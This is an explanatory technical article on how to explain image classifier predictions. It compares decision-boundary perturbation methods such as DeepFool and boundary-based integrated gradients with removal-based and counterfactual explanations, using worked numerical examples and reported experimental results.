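# Explaining classifier predictions by decision-boundary perturbations, counterfactuals and removal

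## Three meanings of an influential region

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog breeds, handwritten digits, or healthy and diseased lungs. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from many labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rules they use. Researchers in explainable AI try to recover some of the reasons for a prediction after it is made. Often they want to know which parts of a single image were responsible.

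Three families of methods identify the regions of an image that influence a classifier's prediction. Boundary methods look for the smallest change to the image that flips the prediction. Removal-based methods hide parts of the image and measure how much the classifier's score for its prediction drops. Counterfactual methods produce a realistic alternative image that gets a different label. Even when all three work correctly on the same image, they can identify different regions because they define influence differently.

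A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. A 224 × 224 colour photograph becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. The network uses this list to compute a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. If there are only two categories, the network can compute a single score and use its sign to choose the label.

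Every possible image is then a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the labels divide that space into territories. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the decision boundary between two categories i and j as the set of inputs x where the scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). They point out that these boundaries describe a classifier completely, since knowing where they all lie is enough to know the label of every image. A change of label is called a flip, and it requires the image to cross a boundary.

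The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel brightens slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked pixels by the size of their slopes, reasoning that the pixels with the steepest slopes need to change least to affect the score most. Displaying this ranking over the image gives a region map, which assigns importance to pixels or areas and is also called a heat map, saliency map or attribution. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the slopes are the weights and are the same for every image. In a deep network, the slopes differ from image to image, and each set is accurate only for small changes to its own image.

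### Why anyone checks the regions

People usually look for influential regions because they suspect that a classifier is relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the data. Researchers call this failure shortcut learning, and a classifier can do well in testing despite it. The medical examples in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) include surgical markings on skin, chest drains and left–right markers in X-rays, and the hospital an X-ray came from.

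Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, looked for this in chest X-rays with five conditions. They trained networks on whole X-rays, then tested them on images with the lungs blacked out and on images with only the lungs left. For all five conditions, the networks did better on the images without lungs than on the images with only lungs. The team also trained and tested networks on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lung area. The lowest AUC they report for these networks was 0.74, on pneumonia. AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray got 0.60.

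Some of this may have a legitimate explanation, since an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can show outside the lung outline. Pneumonia is harder to explain this way because it is a disease of the lung itself. The result was different for photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. Networks that were never shown the disc scored 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, which is about what one would hope for.

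*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same worry by using an image editor to add a chosen disease to real X-rays. Two radiologists found 745 of 800 edited images realistic. When the editor added a lung mass, Ark+, a large current model, also raised its estimates for all the other diseases, by 20 to 58 percentile points. For most diseases, the editor added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of images, so a model that reports one may be right, but this hardly explains a higher estimate for hernia.

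### Three questions about one image

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the user's request as "which features mattered, and by how much?" It sounds like a definite question. Yet they cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means unrelated orders. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to the methods' different mathematical assumptions, and consider it usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct. For the three families the request splits into these questions:

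- What is the smallest change that would flip the label?
- What does the score lose if this region is absent?
- What would a plausible image with another label look like?

Removal and plausible alternatives are easy to confuse because both involve altering a region and checking the output. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes removal as modifying a region and measuring how much the output changes, and a visual counterfactual as a generated image that must look plausible and get a different prediction.

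A picture with only three regions is enough to pull the answers apart. Each region has a single brightness, which cannot go below zero, and in the picture at hand the brightnesses are x = (1, 4, 0). Region 1 is dim, region 2 is bright and region 3 is black. The classifier has two labels, A and B, and the score

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 3.5.

The classifier labels a picture A when its score f is positive. This picture scores 3 + 4 − 0 − 3.5 = 3.5, so its label is A. The boundary is the flat surface where f = 0. Brightness in regions 1 and 2 raises the score, and brightness in region 3 lowers it.

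Start with the smallest change, taking size to mean straight-line distance (one measure among several). The shortest way from a point to a flat surface runs at right angles to it, which here means along the weights w = (3, 1, −2). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the step as

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and 3.5 / 14 = 0.25, so

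r = −0.25 × (3, 1, −2) = (−0.75, −0.25, +0.5).

The picture moves to (0.25, 3.75, 0.5), where the score is 0.75 + 3.75 − 1 − 3.5 = 0. This point is on the boundary, and any further step in the same direction makes the picture a B. The length of the move is √(0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0.25), about 0.94. Region 1 changes most, so it is the most influential region on this reading.

Removal starts from the original picture and takes out one region at a time, setting the brightness there to a replacement value of zero. Other choices are a blur or an average.

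- Without region 1: 0 + 4 − 0 − 3.5 = 0.5, a loss of 3.
- Without region 2: 3 + 0 − 0 − 3.5 = −0.5, a loss of 4.
- Without region 3: 3 + 4 − 0 − 3.5 = 3.5, a loss of 0.

Region 2 ranks first under removal, and it is the only region whose removal flips the label by itself. It ranked last in the smallest change because its weight is low, so each unit of brightness changed there has little effect on the score. Removing a region changes the score by its weight times the brightness present, which is high in region 2.

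For the plausible alternative, knowing the classifier is not enough. One also has to know which pictures occur. Suppose region 2 is a fixed background with brightness 4 in every natural picture, while regions 1 and 3 share a light that fades in one as it grows in the other, by the rule x₃ = 2 − 2x₁. The original picture obeys, since 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The boundary point (0.25, 3.75, 0.5) does not: its background has dimmed, and its third region ought to be 1.5. Blacking out region 1 or region 2 also makes a picture that never occurs. Putting the two rules into the score gives

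f = 3x₁ + 4 − 2(2 − 2x₁) − 3.5 = 7x₁ − 3.5,

which is zero when x₁ = 0.5, and then x₃ = 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The only plausible picture on the boundary, and so the nearest, is (0.5, 4, 1). Its score is 1.5 + 4 − 2 − 3.5 = 0, as it should be. It lies √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12, from the original, a little further than the unrestricted change. Region 3 moves most, and it also accounts for 2 of the 3.5 points of score that disappear. This time region 3 comes first.

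| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to the boundary | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Score lost when set to zero | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Change to the nearest plausible boundary picture | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | 3, 1, 2 |

Removal and the plausible alternative rank the regions in opposite orders. This is not due to noise or approximation, because the classifier can be written in one line and every entry in the table is exact.

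### Absent evidence

Region 3 is black in the original picture, and the label A depends on its staying dark. Brightening only this region lowers the score by two points per unit, so the label becomes B once its value passes 1.75. Removal to black gives the region no importance, because its value is already zero. Region 3 is therefore an example of absent evidence, which is something missing from the input whose addition would flip the prediction.

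*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) takes the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where doctors often use the absence of a symptom to make a diagnosis. Its example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms would fit flu or pneumonia, and the missing sputum and chills point to flu. The paper's method looks for pertinent negatives in a neural network's predictions by searching for a minimal addition to an image that changes its label. On one handwritten 3, it picked out a small missing horizontal line at the top that would make the digit a 5. The digits were light strokes on black, so "absent" could mean a pixel value of zero.

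Photographs lack this convenience, because black pixels can be part of the subject. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and defines absence without reference to pixel values. Under its definition, a unit in a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a negative weight on green, just as label A has a negative weight on region 3. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method for making region maps, highlighted only the pixels of other colours that were present.

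Hesse and colleagues also tried the method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which finds regions to swap between an image and one from another class to push the classifier towards that other class. The method found the green pixel but did not show whether its presence or its absence mattered. To fix this, Hesse and colleagues compute the region map for a class on images from other classes, where the missing feature is present and shows up as a negative contribution.

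The oversight had consequences in an experiment with skin lesions. Hesse and colleagues put a colourful patch on every benign training image, then used a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The corrected network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but 17 per cent of those with one, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Extending the correction to the "malignant" score raised the 17 per cent to only 43.

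### Who argues for what

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue for explaining a classification by the decision boundary. For a linear classifier like the one above, they call the direction perpendicular to the boundary "the only vector that faithfully explains the model's classification", and they extend the idea to nearby boundaries in deep networks. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue for measuring a feature's influence by the effect of removing it, and they show that 26 existing methods work this way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argue for showing people a close alternative that would have changed the decision. For example, a loan applicant refused on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would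 have been enough.

The positions are more similar than their names suggest. Covert and colleagues describe removal as a "subtractive counterfactual", the everyday reasoning in which someone imagines that an event had not happened and considers whether the outcome would have changed. Wachter and colleagues regard the DeepFool perturbation as a counterfactual under another name. The disagreement is over which alternative inputs should count. In the three-region example, the smallest change could go anywhere in the space, removal could only switch regions off, and the plausible alternative had to stay on a line.

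Wachter and colleagues consider it at least as important for the alternative to come from a "possible world" as for it to be close to the original. In 2017 they thought this was not yet feasible for images, because nobody could characterise the space of real images well enough. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues used image generators to look for small, realistic changes that alter the classifier's decision.

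## How the smallest flipping change is found

In the three-region picture, the boundary was flat, so one formula gave the smallest flipping change. A deep network's boundary is curved and lies in a space with thousands of dimensions, so finding the smallest change requires a search.

Write δ for a change to an image x, with one number per pixel. The problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x),

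where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change by some chosen measure. Usually every pixel of x + δ must also stay within the range an image can hold. Most methods for solving this come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets them wrong. People in that field call such a method an attack, whatever its user wants it for.

A change δ alters a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, by w·δ, so reaching the boundary takes w·δ = −f(x). Any δ splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles adds length and does nothing to the score, so the shortest δ has none of it and equals t·w for some number t. Putting that into the condition gives t‖w‖² = −f(x), which yields the formula used on the three-region picture:

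δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. An image with a high score can therefore still lie close to the boundary if ‖w‖ is large.

### The measure of size decides the answer

The derivation used straight-line distance as the size of a change. Other measures of size give a different smallest change, even for the flat boundary in the three-region example, where the score is 3.5 and the weights are (3, 1, −2).

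Suppose the search lets each region change by at most ε (a limit on the ℓ∞ norm). The score falls most when every region moves by the full ε in whichever direction lowers it. The total drop is then (3 + 1 + 2)ε = 6ε. Flipping the prediction takes a drop of 3.5, so ε = 3.5 / 6, or about 0.583. All three regions change by the same amount, so a map of those amounts is flat.

If we measure a change by summing its absolute size over the regions (the ℓ1 norm), the smallest flipping change alters the region with the steepest weight as much as it can before altering any other. Region 1 has the steepest weight, but flipping the prediction with it alone would mean darkening it by 3.5 / 3, or about 1.17, and its brightness is only 1 and cannot go below zero. Blacking it out removes 3 points, and brightening region 3, which has the next steepest weight, by 0.25 removes the other 0.5. Region 2 does not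 change.

| What the search keeps small | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | 0.94 |
| Largest single change | −0.583 | −0.583 | +0.583 | 0.583 |
| Total change | −1 | 0 | +0.25 | 1.25 |

The size of a change can also be measured by the number of regions it alters. Changing one region is enough to flip the label, either by dimming region 2 by 3.5 or by brightening region 3 by 1.75, so these two changes tie. Region 1, which straight-line distance ranks first, is excluded because removing it did not flip the label.

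Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a formula that covers every measure that adds up the p-th powers of the changes. For a linear score, it makes each pixel's change proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2, which is straight-line distance, the power is 1 and the changes are proportional to the size of the weights. As p grows, the power falls towards 0 and the changes even out. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit and nearly all the change lands on the pixel with the largest |wᵢ|. The choice of p therefore affects how concentrated the map is, and nothing in the classifier determines that choice. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, call the choice of distance a difficult question and use two of the standard measures for consistency with earlier work.

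### DeepFool step by step

DeepFool applies the linear formula repeatedly to a score that is not linear. With two classes and a score whose sign gives the label, it runs as follows:

1. At the current image xᵢ, compute the score f(xᵢ) and its slopes ∇f(xᵢ).
2. Treat the score as linear with those slopes and step to the boundary it would then have, using δᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².
3. Check the real label at the new image. If it has not changed, go back to the first step from there.
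4. Add up all the steps and multiply the sum by 1.02, because the steps tend to settle on the boundary without crossing it.

A picture with two regions, of brightness x₁ and x₂, and the score f = x₁x₂ − 1 shows how this works when the boundary is curved. The picture starts at (3, 1), where the score is 2. The slope for each region is the brightness of the other, so the slopes are (1, 3) and the first step is −(2/10) × (1, 3) = (−0.2, −0.6). This leads to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 0.12 instead of 0 because the step assumed a straight boundary. The slopes there are (0.4, 2.8), so the second step is (−0.006, −0.042), which leads to (2.794, 0.358) and a score of about 0.0003. The extra 2 per cent then moves the picture across the boundary.

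The total change before that last push is (−0.206, −0.642), whose length is 0.674. But the nearest point on this boundary is about (2.923, 0.342), at a distance of 0.662. DeepFool's change is only 2 per cent too long, yet it alters region 1 by 0.206, whereas the true minimum alters it by 0.077. Each step moves towards the boundary from where the last one ended, and the procedure never checks the result against the original picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the procedure is greedy and may miss the minimum, though they believe it comes close. The 2 per cent error in length hardly matters for measuring robustness, but the error in direction matters more when the change is read as a map of important regions.

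With many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between the current class and each other class. It divides the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest boundary. That boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 2 points with a gradient difference of length 1 is an estimated 2 units away, while a class that trails by 6 points with a gradient difference of length 6 is only 1 unit away.

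Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The changes it found averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's length and took an average of 0.8 seconds to find. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by an equal size in a single step, needed changes averaging 4.7 per cent.

### Other ways to search

Penalty-based searches minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for not flipping the label. Carlini and colleagues describe the best-known version, by Carlini and Wagner, which picks a target label and minimises d(x, x′) + c · g(x′). Here d is the distance from the original, and g is how far the target class's score is below the leading class's, or zero once the target leads. If c is too small, the label never flips, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the user tries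 several values. Wachter and colleagues proposed an objective of much the same form for counterfactuals.

Projected gradient descent starts with a budget, which limits how far each pixel can change. It repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and after each step it moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it. A run either finds a flip within the budget or fails, so a user who wants the smallest change has to repeat it with the budget halved or raised.

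All of these methods need the slopes of the score, which someone outside the company that runs a classifier may not have. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the black-box setting as one where only the outputs are available, and sometimes the output is just a label. A search can still start from another image that has a different label. Repeatedly halving the line between that image and the original finds a point on the boundary. The search then moves along the boundary towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the other label. This can take many queries. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) lists later methods that need fewer, because they estimate the boundary's local direction or exploit its low curvature.

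### Upper and lower bounds

None of these searches is guaranteed to find the smallest change, because the units inside the network can be on or off in so many combinations. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), so it is off when its input z is negative and on when z is positive, in which case it passes z through unchanged. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network becomes linear, and a standard technique, linear programming, can quickly find the smallest flipping change compatible with that pattern, at least for the largest-change and total-change measures. But a network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and the smallest flipping change could be in any of them.

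Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, attribute the difficulty to this choice of pattern. They study whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits, which includes whether any image within a given distance gets another label. Katz and colleagues had announced in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in their proof. NP-completeness means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow, and that none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

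The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 0 when all three inputs are 0. It equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, because the ReLU outputs 0 whenever its input is zero or negative. The sum of these outputs is the number of satisfied clauses, so a method that could always find an input for which the sum equals the total number of clauses could solve any such puzzle. The problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

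Even approximating the smallest change is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for the total-change measure can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of units. These results are about the worst possible networks, so trained networks could be easier.

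One can bound the size of the smallest flipping change from above and below. Any flipping change that an attack finds gives an upper bound, since the smallest can be no larger. A lower bound requires a proof that no change up to some size flips the label. Verification methods produce such proofs.

Weng and colleagues compute a lower bound on the smallest flipping change by replacing each undecided unit with two straight lines, one above and one below. For example, if a unit's input z can range from −1 to 3, then max(0, z) always lies between 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). Carrying these lines through the network gives linear lower and upper bounds on each score. If the current label still leads in the worst case, no change within the range of changes being tested can flip it. The bounds came within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum on small networks, and the calculation was more than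 10,000 times faster than the exact one.

That gap has been hard to close with straight-line approximations. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) computed the exact smallest flipping change for small networks that read handwritten digits, and found that the best certified lower bound was less than half the true value under the largest-change measure. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the lower bounds for ten digits were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from projected gradient descent, except for networks trained to be easy to verify.

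Carlini and colleagues measured how much larger an attack's changes are than the smallest change that flips the prediction. They attacked a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units 90 times, using ten images with nine target labels each. After each attack they searched for the true minimum by bisection, using the exact verifier Reluplex to check at each step whether a smaller change would work. When they measured a change by its largest alteration to any single pixel, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases, and in those the attack's changes were on average about 12 per cent larger than the proven minimum. The finished cases had smaller changes than the rest, so the average may not hold for all 90. In many instances the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's answer. The attack had settled in a local minimum, and restarting it from random nearby points did not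 help much.

Verifiers have improved a good deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool α,β-CROWN came first among 13. The tool combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case where an undecided unit is on and another where it is off. Each case has tighter bounds, and the tool keeps splitting until it settles every case or runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem.

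The organisers also had to change the competition's rules because of rounding. A flipping input very close to the boundary can lose its new label when a different program runs the same network, since computers round arithmetic in different ways. The organisers now check every flipping input in one fixed software environment and treat borderline cases separately. The smallest flipping change ends on the boundary by definition, so it needs some overshoot, like DeepFool's, to make the flip dependable.

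### Training a network to produce the change

DeepFool and similar methods run a new search for every image. In *EMAP*, Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019) proposed training a network to output the flipping change directly for any classifier, including the many that have no usable slopes. A random forest, for instance, takes a vote among decision trees, so its output changes in jumps.

EMAP therefore needs two networks. The first learns to imitate the black-box classifier from its labels and, unlike the classifier, provides slopes. The second receives an input x and outputs a change g(x). It is trained to minimise the first network's error on x + g(x), counting the opposite label as correct, plus the length of g(x) multiplied by a weight λ. After training, a single pass through the second network gives the change for a new input.

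The main test used a random forest of 200 trees and the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The imitation agreed with the forest on 98 per cent of test points. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues reversed the signs of the changes and compared them with the explanations from LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs around each input. The mean cosine similarity was 0.936, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. It rose to 0.964 when they left out the tenth of points with the shortest changes.

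LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 points. EMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.013 seconds to explain all 2,000. Excluding training, EMAP was about 16,000 times faster, which is four orders of magnitude rather than the five the paper claims. Including training, it was four times faster, and its total time drops below LIME's after about 500 explanations.

Agreement was much lower, at 0.688, on data that Chapman-Rounds and colleagues built to have an unclear boundary, with a cluster of one class inside the other class's region. They describe LIME's output in the cluster as correct but misleading, because it follows the general trend and does not indicate a problem. EMAP's changes there were partly wrong but extremely short, and the researchers propose treating a short change as a warning of low confidence.

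*FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) presents the method under a new name and reports the same half-moons similarity and timings. Its main text omits the 0.688 result and the section on stability, which had reported a similarity of 0.95 between two separately trained runs on handwritten digits. An argument for why the method should agree with LIME replaces that section. If the boundary is nearly flat around a point, the shortest change is perpendicular to the boundary, and so are the weights of a good local linear model. This also suggests why the two methods might disagree where the boundary is unclear.

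FIMAP adds examples from census data, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. In one, the change turns a Black man into a white man, and the prediction flips to the higher income. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues write that changing the race was sufficient, but the example does not isolate race, because the same change also makes him four and a half years older and adds nearly three working hours a week. Measuring the size of a change is also harder here, because someone has to decide how many years of age equal a change of race. The two papers settle this by setting the penalty to 0.1 for numerical features and 2.0 for categories, because lower penalties on categories gave changes too sweeping to be informative.

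### The surfaces being searched

Swaminathan and Akgün recently tested whether the region of images that a classifier gives the same label has holes in it. They joined four images with the same label in a loop that stayed inside the region, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stayed inside. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. On an artificial region with a known hole, the procedure correctly failed unless the hole was smaller than the test's resolution, so the real classifiers could still have holes that small.

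As far as anyone has tested, each territory is in one piece, but the territories are not always convex. A linear classifier's territories are convex, meaning that every blend of images with the same label keeps that label. In the six networks, the plain blend of the four images stayed inside the territory in only 6.5 to 41.5 per cent of cases, depending on the network. A territory that is not convex can give a search several local minima.

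In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track how the distance from images to the boundary changed during training. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the data, then declined even while the networks were still becoming more accurate. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, largely prevented the decline. Since DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance, part of the trend could in principle come from the search finding tighter bounds on more fully trained networks.

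Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimated the boundary's surface area by sampling points and counting how many had a flip within a short distance. More accurate convolutional networks, the standard design for images, had boundaries with less surface area, but the pattern was less stable for other networks. They also noticed that after very long training, the slopes far from the boundary often shrink to zero, so a search that follows slopes has no direction to take from there.

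For each of 100 small photographs, Paiton and colleagues found the closest boundary point, then repeated the search until they had 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. In an ordinary network, the changes became noticeable to the eye only beyond about the fiftieth direction. The boundary also tended to stay close in the directions between these, which is evidence against an older idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. In ordinary networks the boundary curved away from the image on average. Adversarial training made it flatter, so DeepFool's linear steps should be more accurate on adversarially trained networks.

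The smallest change may be only a little smaller than dozens of perpendicular alternatives, which complicates its use as an explanation because two perpendicular changes can alter entirely different pixels. If an alternative is only 10 per cent longer than the minimum, a search with errors like those Carlini and colleagues measured could return it instead, which would change the region map.

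## The case for explaining by the decision boundary

A label depends only on which side of a boundary an image falls. Wang and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a classification should identify the features that put the image on that side of the boundary. Many directions raise a linear classifier's score, but only the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, describes how the boundary divides the two classes. In the three-region picture, the normal was (3, 1, −2). It gives region 3 a weight of −2 even though that region is black, and computing it doesn't require choosing a replacement value.

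A linear classifier's gradient is this same normal, so an ordinary gradient map already explains the boundary. In a deep network this can fail.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

A ReLU network divides the space of images into flat-sided cells. All images in a cell activate the same units, and the network is linear within the cell. The decision boundary is therefore made up of flat pieces in different cells. If an image's cell contains a piece of the boundary, the gradient at the image is perpendicular to that piece. Otherwise, the gradient is perpendicular to a flat surface that may not be a boundary anywhere near the image.

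A picture with two regions, each with a brightness from 0 to 3, is enough to show the problem. Let the score be

f = min(x₁ − 1, 3x₂ − 3),

so the label is A when both regions are brighter than 1. A ReLU network can compute this score, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). At the picture (2.5, 1.6) the two terms are 1.5 and 1.8. The score is the smaller one, 1.5, and its gradient is (1, 0), which gives region 2 no importance. Yet dimming region 2 by 0.6 is enough to reach the boundary, while region 1 would have to lose 1.5. The nearest boundary point is (2.5, 1), where the slopes are (0, 3).

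As a first remedy, Wang and colleagues measure the slopes at the boundary. Their boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the closest image that the classifier labels differently. In the example, this gradient is (0, 3), so region 2 gets all the importance.

With more than two classes, the boundary between classes c and j is where f_c = f_j, so its normal is the gradient of the difference f_c − f_j. BSM's definition uses the gradient of f_c alone, which need not point in the same direction.

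Finding the closest boundary point is also hard, for the reasons given in the last section. In this example, DeepFool would start in the direction (1, 0) and stop at (1, 1.6), two and a half times as far away as the nearest boundary point. Wang and colleagues run several attacks on each image and keep the closest point any of them finds where the prediction flips.

### Integrating from the boundary

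The second remedy builds on integrated gradients, which compares an image x with a baseline x′, often a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the amount the pixel changed:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

The pixels' values add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in score between the two images. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists two requirements behind the method. If the image and the baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero value. Two networks that compute the same function must also get the same explanation.

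For a linear score the slopes are constant, so each value is the weight times the change in brightness. With a black baseline, the values for the three-region picture are (3, 4, 0). These are the same as the losses from removal, including the zero for the black region.

Boundary-based integrated gradients, or BIG, uses the nearest boundary point as the baseline. For the three-region picture, that point is (0.25, 3.75, 0.5), and its attributions are (2.25, 0.25, 1). They add up to the score of 3.5 and rank the regions in the same order as the smallest change that flips the prediction did.

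In the two-region picture, the ordinary version depends heavily on its baseline:

| Map of the picture (2.5, 1.6) | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| BSM | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from black (0, 0) | 0.33 | 4.17 |
| Integrated gradients from white (3, 3) | −0.5 | 0 |
| BIG | 0 | 1.5 |

From black, region 2 receives 93 per cent of the total. From white, it receives nothing.

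Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in photographs of dogs. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a dog gets little importance when its colour matches the baseline. The network labelled one photograph of a black dog and a white dog as Labrador retriever. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigned importance to the white dog's body, whereas BIG assigned most of it to the black dog. When the researchers edited out the black dog, the label changed to English foxhound, but it stayed the same when they edited out only the white dog. This supports BIG's map, though the result comes from a single photograph and editing out a dog is itself a form of removal.

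### How the boundary maps performed

The main test used 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and two versions of ResNet50, a common image classifier, one with standard training and one robust. Wang and colleagues measured how well each map matched the boxes that people had drawn around the labelled objects in ImageNet. In the results below, overlap compares the box with the area of positive importance, share in box is the proportion of all positive importance that falls inside the box, and positive share is the proportion of importance inside the box that is positive. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

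| Model and measure | BIG | BSM | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: overlap | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Standard: share in box | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Standard: positive share | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Robust: overlap | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Robust: share in box | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
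| Robust: positive share | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

BIG also did best on a fourth measure, how tightly the importance clusters. But BSM, the purest version of the idea, did no better than the plain gradient on the standard model. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that one piece of the boundary provides too little information, and that BIG does better because its path crosses several cells.

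BIG's largest lead is on the positive share, but that lead partly results from how BIG is constructed, so overlap and share in box are better evidence. An attack moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the score, so moving back towards the original raises it. For a linear score, BIG's value for pixel i is f·wᵢ²/‖w‖², which is never negative when f is positive, wherever the pixel lies.

The search for the boundary also found a change in the predicted class for only 72 per cent of images on the standard model and 74 per cent on the robust one. For the rest, the "boundary" map started from the last image that the first attack had reached, which had not crossed any boundary.

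Wang and colleagues also study robust models, whose gradient maps other researchers had already found easier to read. They prove that if the slopes change by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at an image differs from the boundary normal by at most λ times the distance to the boundary. The ordinary gradient is therefore a good substitute for the boundary normal when the slopes change slowly. In the experiment, the average distance between the gradient map and BSM fell from 8.48 on the standard model to 0.41 on the robust one, and the distance between integrated gradients and BIG fell from 17.07 to 0.69. Smaller slopes could explain some of these drops, since two maps also get closer together when all their values shrink.

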